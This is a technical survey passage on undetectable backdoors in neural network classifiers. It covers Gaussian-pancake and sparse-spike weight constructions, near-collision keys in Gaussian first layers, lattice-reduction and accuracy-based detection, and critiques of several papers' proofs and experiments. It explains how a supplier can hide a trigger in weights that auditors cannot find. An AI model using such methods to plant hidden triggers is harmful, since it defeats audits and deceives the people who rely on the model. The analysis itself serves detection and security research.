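The lattice problems are not known to be NP-hard at these approximation factors, as Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) state in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*. van Harskamp (2025) overstates the case in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* by describing detecting the pancakes as "believed to be NP-hard".

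### Averages barely register the stripes

A spectral test measures how much the weight vectors vary in each direction and looks for a direction with unusual variance. The pancakes' layers are closely spaced and follow the height of the bell curve, so their variance along the secret direction is almost exactly 1, as it would be for honest weights. The difference shrinks roughly as e^(−8π²d) and is below 10⁻³⁰⁰ at d = 10, whereas chance alone moves a variance measured from 1,200 weight vectors by about 0.04. Higher moments, such as the average fourth power, match almost as closely.

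The stripes show up in a histogram along the secret direction, but the auditor has to choose a direction very close to it to see them. At d = 100, the layers are 0.05 apart. In a histogram along a direction three degrees off, neighbouring layers blur together until the remaining ripple is a few parts in a billion. Fewer than one in 10¹²⁰ directions is within three degrees of the secret one.

An auditor with unlimited time could try every possible secret direction. Song and colleagues analyse this kind of search for a closely related problem, where each sample includes a slightly noisy cosine of the secret inner product. Their algorithm tries a finely spaced set of directions and counts how many samples are consistent with each. It needs a number of samples only about d times a logarithmic factor, but its running time is exponential in d.

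Statistical-query algorithms are a broad class that includes most spectral and moment-based methods. They have no access to individual samples, only to approximate averages of chosen functions over the data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier proofs, which rely on no unproven assumption, that such algorithms need more than polynomial effort on problems closely related to CLWE. However, bounds of this kind can hold even when there is no noise and a different kind of algorithm solves the problem quickly. A statistical-query bound is therefore weak evidence of hardness unless there is also a reduction from a lattice problem.

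### Lattice reduction succeeds when the layers are too thin

The LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, succeeds. It finds fairly short vectors in a lattice in polynomial time. For a one-dimensional example, suppose two weights are 0.75 and −1.25, and the auditor knows only that multiplying both by some secret number ω gives exact half-integers. The ratio of the weights is −0.6, or −3/5, so the auditor guesses that the half-integers are 3/2 and −5/2, and gets ω = 1.5/0.75 = 2.

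In d dimensions, the auditor takes d + 1 weight vectors. There must be numbers λ₁, …, λ_(d+1), not all zero, for which the combination λ₁g₁ + … + λ_(d+1)g_(d+1) is zero, and these are easy to compute. Taking the inner product with 2ω gives

λ₁K₁ + … + λ_(d+1)K_(d+1) = 0,

where each K is an unknown odd integer, because 2⟨g, ω⟩ is odd when ⟨g, ω⟩ is an exact half-integer. LLL can find integers that satisfy such an equation. Once the auditor has them, ω follows from ordinary linear equations.

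LLL may return integers larger than the shortest solution by a factor exponential in d, so the λs need enough digits to rule out false solutions. Song and colleagues prove that about d³ binary digits are enough for their cosine problem. Their method recovers the secret from d + 1 samples if the noise is at most exp(−(d log d)³). The method in *Continuous LWE* needed about d² noiseless samples.

*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) applied LLL directly to noiseless pancakes and again recovered the direction from d + 1 samples. Known lower bounds show that two other powerful families of algorithms, low-degree polynomials and the sum-of-squares hierarchy, need more samples than that. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) reached a similar conclusion for any distribution that is discrete or nearly discrete along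 the hidden direction.

This is consistent with the hardness theorem, whose approximation factor is about d/β. Exponentially thin layers correspond to finding lattice vectors within an exponential factor of the shortest, which LLL already does. With inverse-polynomial noise the factor is polynomial, and no known efficient algorithm achieves that. For noise levels in between, such as exp(−√d), Song and colleagues conjecture that the problem is still hard.

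### What rounding does

A weight file stores each number to limited precision, and rounding adds its own noise to ⟨g, ω⟩. If the rounding errors are independent, their effect on the inner product has a standard deviation of about 0.29 times the rounding step, multiplied by the length of ω. For d = 100, where ω has length 20, this gives the following:

| Storage of the weights | Typical shift in ⟨g, ω⟩ | Effect on the trigger |
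|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0.004 | features still reverse almost exactly |
| 256 even steps from −4 to 4 | 0.18 | features reverse at about 53 per cent strength on average |
| 16 even steps from −4 to 4 | 2.9 | the pattern is gone |

With 256 steps, confident classifications would probably still flip and marginal ones might not.

Rounding does not help an auditor detect the pattern. If a test worked on rounded weights, an auditor with the unrounded weights could round them and run the test, which the theorem rules out. Rounding can even hide a carelessly planted backdoor whose layers are thin enough for LLL to find at full precision. The method of Song and colleagues needs on the order of a million bits per number at d = 100, and a 16-bit file stores only 16 bits per weight.

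### Two implementations

Van Harskamp built the backdoor into a small network that decides whether a point lies inside a circle. An honest network had an accuracy of 99.36 per cent, and the backdoored one 99.31 per cent. Adding the key to the inputs reduced the backdoored network's accuracy to 6.62 per cent, so nearly every answer flipped. Adding random noise instead reduced it to 50.19 per cent. All figures are averages over ten runs with 2,000 inputs each.

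The task is only two-dimensional, so the experiment tests the trigger but not the hiding. The code also departs slightly from the distribution in the theorem. It draws Gaussian vectors and shifts each one to the nearest layer, which raises the variance along the secret direction by about one twelfth of the squared spacing between layers. This excess shrinks only polynomially with d, so a spectral test with enough weight vectors could detect it.

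Collins and colleagues used 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units and a secret spread over 10 inputs. With a tolerance τ of 1/10, the key flipped 87 per cent of classifications in one experiment and 83 per cent in another, well below the near-certainty stated in the theorem. They traced the shortfall to the tolerance, which made the error bound 2πτ√m about 22, far too large to guarantee a flip. Reducing τ to 1/1,000 lowered the bound to 0.22 and raised the flip rate to at least 99.8 per cent. Random fake keys flipped about 49 per cent of classifications at either setting.

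The variance calculation explains why the statistical tests that Collins and colleagues ran on the weights found nothing. These tests would miss the pattern even at sizes where the lattice problem is easy. Collins and colleagues also expected detection to become easier as the secret spread over a larger share of the inputs. Under the reduction, detection should become harder, because the lattice problem gains dimensions as the secret spreads. Their measurements showed no trend in either direction.

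### What the key is worth

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the trigger is much smaller than the change needed for a naturally occurring adversarial example, which they put at about √n. Bogdanov and colleagues report that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn observed that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, which undercuts this advantage.

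A likely reason is that even honest networks of this kind are very sensitive to changes in their input. If an input moves a distance r, the correlation between its old and new features, averaged over honest random weights, is exp(−2π²r²). That is below 1 per cent at r = ½, and the key in the d = 100 example has length 20. The results with fake keys suggest that an attacker who can query the model might need only a few random shifts to flip its output on a typical input. Such an attack must work about equally well on honest networks, since otherwise it could be used to detect the hidden pattern.

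The observation does not affect the undetectability proof. The network still contains a pattern that no efficient test can find, and the key still gives its holder one fixed vector that works on nearly every input. But the observation means this backdoor adds little to what an attacker could do anyway.

Anyone who sees an input both before and after activation can also recover the key ω by subtracting one from the other, and then trigger the backdoor on any other input. A suspected key is quick to check. In a network without the backdoor, each ⟨g, ω⟩ has about a 2 per cent chance of falling within 0.01 of a half-integer, so 20 weight vectors would all do so by chance in about one in 10³⁴ networks. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use of the same offset might show up in stored input logs, even though the weights reveal nothing.

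The supplier must control the random numbers and also needs the first layer to stay fixed, whereas most neural networks train every layer. At d = 100, independent random changes of 0.01 to each weight would shift ⟨g, ω⟩ by about 0.2, enough to weaken the trigger considerably. This is only a rough guide, because gradient descent does not make independent random changes. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can be made to survive further training, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

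## A sparse direction hidden in weight covariance

The periodic construction needs a network that computes cosines, but most modern networks use ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For these networks, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a simpler pattern in which the first-layer weights vary slightly more along one secret direction than along any other. Unlike Gaussian pancakes, which match the variance of honest weights almost exactly, this pattern changes the variance. Standard statistical tools are designed to detect such changes, so the pattern stays hidden only if the excess is small and the direction involves only a few of the inputs.

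### The sparse PCA detection problem

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data varies most. In the detection version of sparse PCA, an auditor receives m vectors of d numbers each and has to decide whether they came from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

In the first distribution, all the numbers are independent and standard normal. In the second, the variance is 1 + θ along an unknown unit vector v with only k nonzero entries, and 1 in every direction perpendicular to v. In a network, each sampled vector holds the weights of one hidden unit, so d is the number of inputs and m is the number of hidden units.

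Anyone who knows v can take its inner product with each vector and average the squares. The average is close to 1 + θ if there is a spike and close to 1 if there isn't, with a random error of about √(2/m).

An auditor who doesn't know v could use ordinary PCA to find the direction with the largest measured variance. But with many directions, some have a high measured variance by chance. When d = m, the largest is about 4 even if the true variance is 1 in every direction. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*, explain that the spike affects this maximum only if θ is larger than about √(d/m).

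Exhaustive search does better because it uses the sparsity. For each set of k inputs, the auditor ignores the others and finds the largest variance in any direction. Berthet and Rigollet prove that the largest of these variances reveals a spike of order √(k log d / m), and that no test can detect much smaller spikes. Computing this maximum is NP-complete in general.

A much faster test checks the variance of the weights on one input at a time. If the nonzero entries of v are equal in size, the weights on each of the k inputs have variance 1 + θ/k. This excess is larger than the random error when θ is larger than about k/√m, ignoring a logarithmic factor for checking all d inputs. According to *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019), the best known polynomial-time algorithms also need θ to be of order k/√m when k is at most about √m.

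For a network with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and k = 50, these formulas give:

| Test | Smallest detectable θ, ignoring constants | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a known v | √(2/m) | 0.014 |
| Exhaustive search | √(k log d / m) | 0.21 |
| Best known fast algorithms | √(k²/m) | 0.5 |
| Ordinary PCA | √(d/m) | 1 |

A spike with θ = 0.3 is therefore in the gap where exhaustive search should work but no known fast algorithm does. Exhaustive search would have to cover about 10¹³⁵ sets of 50 inputs. Constants also matter at this size, and Berthet and Rigollet's explicit bounds guarantee that exhaustive search is 99 per cent reliable here only when θ is above about 1.1.

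### Evidence from planted clique

The evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap comes from a problem about graphs. An ordinary random graph has n points, with each pair connected with probability 1/2. The planted version also picks about k of the points at random and connects every pair among them, forming a clique. The auditor has to tell which kind of graph it is.

The largest clique that arises by chance has about 2 log₂ n points, which is 40 for a million points. A planted clique of 100 points is therefore recognisable in principle. Searching for one takes time of order n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time test can detect a planted clique whose size grows more slowly than √n. Brennan and Bresler list many kinds of algorithm that appear to fail below √n, and several restricted classes,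 including statistical-query algorithms, that provably fail.

Planted clique resembles sparse PCA because both involve a small square block hidden in a large matrix. In a table of which points are connected, the clique is a k × k block of ones. The spike likewise changes only a k × k block of the covariance matrix. Earlier reductions turned each row of the table into one sample vector, which lost some of the structure. Brennan and Bresler instead turn the table into something close to the covariance matrix of a set of samples, then generate vectors to match it. Their reductions show that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect spikes much smaller than k/√m if the planted clique conjecture is true.

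For very sparse spikes, the threshold for sparse PCA depends only on a weaker conjecture. Even if someone found a better clique algorithm and the problem were hard only for cliques smaller than n^α, with α below ½, the threshold would still hold whenever k is smaller than about m^(α/3).

"Hard" here means only that the advantage of every efficient test stays small. A planted clique adds about k²/4 connections on average, while the total typically varies by about 0.35n by chance. An auditor who counts connections therefore has an advantage of about k²/(2√π n), which is 0.003 when n is a million and k is 100. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, prove that, if the conjecture holds, no efficient test does better by more than a vanishing fraction. (Their formula is twice as large because they define advantage as twice |a − b|.) This advantage shrinks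 only as an inverse power of n, so it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

In sparse PCA, the spike also raises the sum of the squares of all the weights, so a different hardness assumption would not make the advantage negligible. The spike adds mθ to this sum on average, and the sum's standard deviation without the spike is √(2md). For small spikes, checking the sum gives an advantage of about 0.28 θ√(m/d), or 0.08 in the example with θ = 0.3.

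Choosing a pattern's distribution more carefully may hide it better. Nagda and Raghavendra show how to generate graphs that contain large cliques, yet every efficient test for the cliques has an advantage below 1/n^D, for any constant D fixed in advance. This result again assumes the planted clique conjecture. They extend part of the construction to a much broader class of problems, but there they prove only that it defeats tests based on low-degree polynomials.

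### Random ReLU networks

In the 2022 construction, Train draws a first-layer weight vector g for each of m hidden units from N(0, I). The network averages ReLU(⟨g, x⟩) over the units and returns +1 if the average exceeds a threshold τ, which Train fits to the data. Backdoor instead draws the weight vectors from N(0, I + θssᵀ), where the key s is a random sparse unit vector with at most k nonzero entries. The trigger replaces an input x with x + λs, which changes at most k entries of x. This can turn a negative classification into a positive one, but not the reverse.

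The trigger works because it increases the spread of the hidden units' inputs. If ⟨g, x⟩ follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of its ReLU is σ/√(2π). With many hidden units, an input u therefore scores close to

√(‖u‖² + θ⟨s, u⟩²) / √(2π).

An input of length 1 that is perpendicular to s scores about 0.40. With θ = 0.3, adding 2s raises the score to 0.99.

But adding the same vector would raise the score of an honest network to 0.89, because this kind of network gives higher scores to longer inputs. Someone without the key could reach 0.99 by adding almost any vector of length 2.28 perpendicular to x. The key therefore shortens the necessary change only from 2.28 to 2, and a simple check on input length would catch both changes. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof and do not try to optimise the construction.

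Their choice of parameters also conflicts with the threshold for fast algorithms. They allow a constant θ, with m proportional to d and k = d^α for any α below ½. But k/√m then tends to zero as the network grows, so a constant θ eventually becomes easy to detect. For example, with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden units, k = 10 and θ = 1, the weights on each of the ten secret inputs have a variance of 1.1, seven standard deviations above 1. The largest deviation expected by chance among 10,000 inputs is about four standard deviations.

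The direction stays hidden only if θ is smaller than k/√m. Goldwasser and colleagues also require λ to be larger than 1/θ, so the trigger has to be longer than √m/k. With k = 50 in the same network, the trigger has to be at least twice as long as a normal input.

### Noise added to trained classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues try to hide the same kind of spike in already trained image classifiers. They change only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where every unit receives every output of the previous layer. They add two random terms to selected weight vectors in these layers. One is Gaussian noise with variance σₙ² in every direction, and the other is a random multiple, with variance σₛ², of a secret sparse vector. The clean reference model receives only the noise.

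An auditor who knows the original weights can subtract them and divide by σₙ, which leaves a sparse PCA problem with θ = σₛ²/σₙ². The security proof reverses this calculation. An analyst who has plain or spiked vectors can multiply them by σₙ, add them to the original weights and run any proposed detector on the resulting model. If the detector can tell backdoored models from noised ones, it also solves sparse PCA. This argument works for any original weights, whether or not their distribution is known.

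The proof for several layers changes them from noised to backdoored one at a time and adds up the distinguishing advantages. This step is less certain, because the secret direction in each layer depends on random choices in the layer before. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no efficient algorithm can recover the direction from the weights of the earlier layers, but a test might use the dependence without recovering the direction.

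The experiments covered three kinds of network on three datasets: CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (house-number digits) and GTSRB (traffic signs). ConvNet is a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 is a deeper one and ViT is a vision transformer. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. All figures are averages over ten runs.

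| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy (%) | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
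| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The overall detector advantage of 0.12 is the average of 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. In most configurations, FeatureRE flagged either every model or none. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two configurations, but each had only ten backdoored and ten clean models, so chance alone could produce sizeable differences.

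A much simpler test, measuring accuracy, does better. The noised copies are within about 0.2 percentage points of the original accuracy, but the backdoored ConvNet and ResNet-18 models lose between 5.9 and 9.1 points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.6 points for noised models and 4.3 for backdoored ones. If these accuracies roughly follow bell curves, flagging every model below 84 per cent would have an advantage of about 0.9. The bank would need to know what accuracy to expect, but would not need to inspect the weights. The vision transformers lose at most 1.4 points, so this test would be much weaker against them.

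The theorem doesn't cover these models because their spikes are too large. If it did, no efficient test could have such a large advantage. The theorem requires θ/k to be well below √(log d / m), where m is now the number of altered weight vectors. For ResNet-18, with d = 512 and m = 10, this threshold is about 0.8. The measured values of θ/k were between 419 and 1,164. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the ratio is compatible with the theorem because it does not systematically increase with layer width across their three architectures. But three architectures cannot establish what happens as width grows indefinitely, and at the sizes they tested, the spikes are hundreds of times too large.

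At this strength, an auditor with the original ResNet-18 weights could expose the backdoor almost every time simply by subtracting them from the weights being audited and adding up the squared differences. In units of σₙ², the squared length of the noise added to each weight vector is about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The spike adds more than 9,000 on average.

In their experiments, Choudhary and colleagues also depart from the theorem by deriving the secret direction from the network's own responses, rather than drawing it at random, and treating it as sparse in a rotated set of coordinates. They argue that the direction remains unpredictable because repeated runs of the optimisation give different results. That may be true, but it does not follow from the hardness of sparse PCA.

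### Directions the network has already learned

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that a noised copy is not a naturally occurring model. They strengthen a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes, and they add no masking noise. A network that can distinguish deer from horses must contain such a direction, so they argue that an attacker can exploit it without introducing foreign structure.

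They tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, in 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. Triggers moved 85 to 100 per cent of images from the source class to the target class, but the same triggers worked on 0 to 96 per cent of images in the unmodified networks. When the vision transformer classified blood cells, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0 to 89 per cent for one pair of classes. For one pair of tissue types, it raised the rate only from 96 to 100 per cent.

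A weaker spike should be harder to detect, but it also makes the trigger less effective. For one pair of blood-cell types, the trigger worked on 19 per cent of images in the unmodified ResNet-18. A spike of θ = 0.01 raised this only to 24 per cent, while θ = 0.1 raised it to 97 per cent with no visible loss of accuracy. At θ = 1 every trigger worked, but accuracy on clean images fell from 98 to 81 per cent. These values of θ are not directly comparable with the thresholds above, which assume a background variance of 1. Across all 16 combinations, the vision transformers lost at most three points of accuracy and the ResNet-18 models up to nine, so an accuracy test would again be useful against some of them.

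Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it. They acknowledge two obstacles to extending the 2022 proof: nobody knows the distribution of trained weights, and the secret direction is not random, so an auditor could estimate it from the network's activations.

The second obstacle removes the main reason to expect computational hardness. Sparse PCA is hard because the auditor doesn't know which direction to check, but an auditor with a good estimate of the direction can quickly measure the variance along it. The auditor must then judge whether that variance is unusual for a trained network. Eggen and colleagues argue that this is hard because training itself produces directions with unusually high variance, so a spike could be mistaken for a learned feature.

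An auditor could test whether the strengthened direction stands out by training clean networks and measuring the same directions in each. Eggen and colleagues exclude this test by assuming that the customer lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train comparable models. That may be true of many customers, but it makes the guarantee weaker than the 2022 definition, which lets the distinguisher run any polynomial-time procedure, including Train. The experiments by Eggen and colleagues therefore leave open whether the direction would stand out among clean models.

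### Whether a noised copy is a fair comparison

Choudhary and colleagues defend the noised copy by arguing that any sound detector has to pass it. But an auditor who has the public original can compare the two files and immediately see that someone changed some weights. If honest suppliers never deliver noised models, the auditor loses nothing by rejecting every such file. Eggen and colleagues' objection is correct on this point.

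They also object that the proof relies on ReLUs, which many newer networks have replaced with smoother functions. The proof uses ReLUs to show that the trigger's signal reaches the output. This objection matters less because the reduction from sparse PCA concerns only the weights and would work with any activation function.

The claim that the noised copy is clean is also limited because the proof that noise leaves a classification unchanged applies only to inputs that the original model classifies by a large enough margin. Choudhary and colleagues assume that nearly all ordinary inputs meet this condition, but that assumption does not cover triggered inputs. In their tests, the noised copies agreed with the originals on 97.17 to 99.97 per cent of clean images, and the triggers worked about equally often on both. This is reasonable evidence that the noise does not itself create a backdoor,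 although it covers only the triggers they tried.

A noised copy would be a fair comparison if honest training also added the noise. Some methods for protecting the privacy of training data add Gaussian noise at every step. Suppose the last step of the agreed training procedure added known, independent noise to the relevant weights, and this noise was large enough to hide a useful spike. The noised distribution would then be the honest distribution, and the single-layer proof would apply directly, provided that the spike was small enough and its direction was random. This would prove undetectability without requiring anyone to know the distribution of the weights before that last step.

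Ordinary training has no such final step. Extending the result to ordinary training would require showing that noised models are computationally indistinguishable from normally trained ones. Backdoored models would then be indistinguishable from normal ones too, because any test's advantage in telling backdoored models from normal ones is at most the sum of its advantages in telling backdoored from noised and noised from normal. Showing that noised and normal models agree on test images would not be enough, because an auditor can also inspect the weights, which can differ visibly even if two models classify every image the same way.

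## A near-collision hidden in a Gaussian layer

Honest random weights contain neither Gaussian pancakes nor sparse spikes, so those patterns stay hidden only because the auditor's computing time is limited. In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bogdanov and colleagues instead use a pattern that honest random weights already contain. A dishonest supplier differs from an honest one mainly in knowing where the pattern is.

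The first layer is a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n and the entries are standard normal. It compresses an input x of n numbers to the m numbers Ax, and the remaining layers, written g, turn these into the output g(Ax). The key is a vector z of +1s and −1s for which Az is nearly zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the second layer receives almost the same numbers for x and x + z, so the network gives almost the same output. Adding a typical ±1 vector instead would change each of the m numbers by about √n, which is 100 when n = 10,000.

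Unlike the backdoors in the previous two sections, which change the output, this one keeps the output the same when it should change, so an altered input still passes for the original. It gives the holder less control than a key that flips classifications, because x + z collides with x, not with a target the holder chooses. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger control is possible.

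### Three constraints on the network

The construction applies to networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a compressing Gaussian matrix that stays frozen during training.
2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

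Undetectability depends only on the first condition. The limit on stretching ensures that a near-collision in the first layer remains one at the output. The limit on shrinking and the third condition are there to stop everyone else from finding collisions. If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could use linear algebra to find a nonzero v with Av = 0, since one always exists when A has more columns than rows. If later layers could merge distant points, an outsider could look for collisions there instead.

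Ordinary ReLUs map every negative number to zero, so Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01. The second condition also excludes any later layer that has fewer units than the one before it, which rules out most ordinary classifiers.

### Why near-collisions exist but are hard to find

With a single row, finding z is the number partitioning problem of splitting n numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp's fast method repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. Starting from 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, it produces 6, 5, 4, 1, then 4, 1, 1, then 3, 1, and finally 2, which is the difference between the two groups' sums. But a perfect split exists, because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4.

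For n random numbers, some split has a difference of order 2⁻ⁿ, ignoring smaller factors, while Karmarkar and Karp's method reaches only 2^(−c(log n)²) for some constant c. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem* (2025) describes this as a statistical-to-computational gap, meaning that probabilistic arguments show that far better solutions exist than known algorithms can find. In *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) prove that, under a standard assumption about lattices, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve the (log n)² in the exponent to (log n)^(3+ε) for any constant ε > 0. Whether (log n)³ is achievable remains open.

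With m rows, the task is called the symmetric binary perceptron problem. It asks for a ±1 vector z for which every entry of Az is at most κ√n in absolute value, so a smaller κ means a closer collision. For any fixed z, one entry meets this limit with probability q, which is about 0.8κ when κ is small. All m entries meet it with probability qᵐ. There are 2ⁿ possible vectors, so the expected number of solutions is

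E[N] = 2ⁿqᵐ.

This equals 1 when q = 2^(−n/m). For a layer with 100 rows and 10,000 columns, κ is then about 10⁻³⁰, so for an honest matrix there should be vectors z that make every entry of Az around 10⁻²⁸. The best known fast algorithm, due to Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, reaches a κ of order √(m/n), which is 0.1 here and corresponds to entries of about 10.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that this gap is real if approximating certain lattice problems is hard in the worst case. Their reduction starts from any lattice in m dimensions and m independent vectors in it:

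1. Draw n random points from a bell curve wide enough that their positions relative to the lattice are almost uniform.
2. Write each point in terms of the m starting vectors and keep only the fractional parts. After a further adjustment, this gives an ordinary random Gaussian matrix, whatever the lattice was.
3. Give the matrix to the supposed solver, which returns a vector of signs.
4. Add up the random points with those signs. The sum is very close to a lattice point, and a small correction gives a lattice vector shorter than the starting ones.

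Repeating this produces shorter and shorter vectors, so a solver that worked on typical random matrices would also work on the hardest lattices. Unlike the original hardness proof for Continuous Learning With Errors, this proof doesn't need a quantum computer. But it requires n to be polynomially larger than m. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open what happens when n/m is a constant such as 3.

Two images can differ by more than 1 in each pixel, so an outsider could also look for collisions whose differences have larger whole-number entries. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies this version of the problem. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random compression, guarantees that A roughly preserves the lengths of a set of vectors chosen in advance if the set is at most exponentially large in m. The set of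 all vectors with whole-number entries from −B to B is larger than that, and A shrinks some of them drastically. The paper gives evidence that efficient algorithms can find vectors that shrink by a factor of about √(m/n)/B, but not by much more. Allowing larger entries therefore helps an outsider by a factor of roughly B.

### Drawing the key before the weights

Finding z from A is hard, so the supplier chooses z first, with n coin tosses, and then draws each row of A to fit it. For each row, the supplier draws a target b from a bell curve with standard deviation √n, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n, and then draws the row from the Gaussian distribution conditioned on having inner product b with z.

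Suppose n = 4, z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and b = 0.02. An ordinary Gaussian draw gives the row (0.9, 0.2, −0.5, 0.6), whose inner product with z is 0.8, or 0.78 more than b. Subtracting 0.78/4 = 0.195 times z gives (0.705, 0.395, −0.695, 0.405), whose inner product with z is 0.02. In a real layer the correction to each weight is much smaller, about 1/√n, or 0.01 when n = 10,000.

Because z is random, one might expect the resulting matrix to be exactly Gaussian, but it is slightly biased. Imagine drawing many pairs of a Gaussian matrix A and a random z, and keeping only the pairs for which Az is small enough. The sampler draws from these surviving pairs. A matrix with 110 solutions survives 1.1 times as often as one with 100, and a matrix with no solutions never survives. If N(A) is the number of solutions, the density of the backdoored matrix is therefore

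ρ₁(A) = ρ₀(A) · N(A)/E[N],

where ρ₀ is the honest Gaussian density. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the two distributions would be identical. Some cryptographic hash functions with secret trapdoors have this property because of their algebraic symmetry. A layer of real-valued weights does not, so the proof has to show that N(A) rarely strays far from its average.

### From solution counts to total variation distance

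Bogdanov and colleagues measure the bias by the Rényi divergence, which here takes the simple form

D₂ = ln(E[N²]/E[N]²).

The total variation distance is at most √(D₂/2). For example, if the standard deviation of N is 7 per cent of its mean, the ratio inside the logarithm is about 1.005, so the total variation distance is at most 0.05.

E[N²] is the sum, over all ordered pairs of ±1 vectors, of the probability that both are solutions. If two vectors agree in exactly half their entries, their images under A are independent and this probability is q²ᵐ. Otherwise it rises by a factor of at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2), where ρ is the share of entries that agree minus the share that disagree. This factor can be enormous for nearly identical vectors, but such pairs are exponentially rare. For nearly all pairs, |ρ| is about 1/√n and the factor is only about 1 + m/(2n), but there are so many of these pairs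 that they account for most of the variation in N.

Averaging over all pairs gives a ratio E[N²]/E[N]² of roughly 1/√(1 − m/n), as long as κ is slightly above the value at which solutions first appear. For 100 rows and 10,000 columns, the ratio is 1.005, as in the example above. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a bound that is looser by a factor of order log(n/m), plus a term that shrinks exponentially with m.

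The remaining trace is a slightly smaller sum of squared weights. Fixing each row's inner product with z removes almost all of the row's variation along z, so the sum falls by about m on average. In this example, it falls by 100 from a total of a million, but it typically varies by about 1,400 by chance. The sum-of-squares test therefore has an advantage of about 0.03. No test can have an advantage above about 0.04, because the total variation distance cannot exceed half the relative standard deviation of N.

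Proving that the key stays secret also requires the Rényi divergence. Suppose an efficient algorithm could find a close collision in one backdoored matrix in 100. A total variation distance of 0.03 would allow this even if the algorithm always failed on honest matrices. But the Rényi divergence D₂ guarantees that an event with probability p under the backdoored distribution has probability at least p²/e^(D₂) under the honest one. The algorithm would therefore succeed on about one honest matrix in 10,000, which contradicts the lattice assumption.

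Every honest layer of this kind therefore has the same weakness, but nobody knows a z for it. An auditor with unlimited time would probably find a z in an honest layer too, so finding one would not show that the supplier had cheated. Knowing z also does not allow a noticeably shorter description of the weights.

### Theorem 7

In the main theorem, the strength of the backdoor is a ratio that compares what the keyholder can do with what anyone else can do. The numerator is an output distance so small that no efficient algorithm without the key can find two different inputs whose outputs are that close, except with negligible probability. The denominator is the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z, over all x. The key is useful only if the ratio is above 1.

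Theorem 7 covers networks with d layers in which the leaky ReLUs have slope α and each later weight matrix stretches some directions at most γ times as much as others. It requires m to grow as some power of n, but more slowly than n itself. Any efficient training procedure for such networks then has a backdoored version that differs only in how it draws the first layer. The two versions produce models within a total variation distance of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, and the strength is at least of order

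α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1))

for any constant ε > 0. The later layers can depend on A in any way that respects the constraints, because processing two samples in the same way cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart. It also follows that the backdoor can lower average accuracy by at most the total variation distance.

The lower bound on strength assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a nonzero integer vector x with modest entries for which every entry of Ax is at most 1/m^ε. This assumption follows from the worst-case hardness of approximating lattice problems, through Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's reduction and its extension in the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues.

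With n = 10,000, m = 100, ten layers, a slope of 0.01 and γ = 1, the formula gives a strength of about ten million, ignoring constants and the factor m^ε. The first layer contributes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but the ten leaky ReLU layers reduce this by a factor of 10²⁰. This assumes that the weights are stored with enough digits. In a file of 32-bit numbers, rounding alone would raise the entries of Az from about 10⁻²⁸ to about 10⁻⁶, which is more than enough to eliminate the remaining guarantee.

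### The experiments

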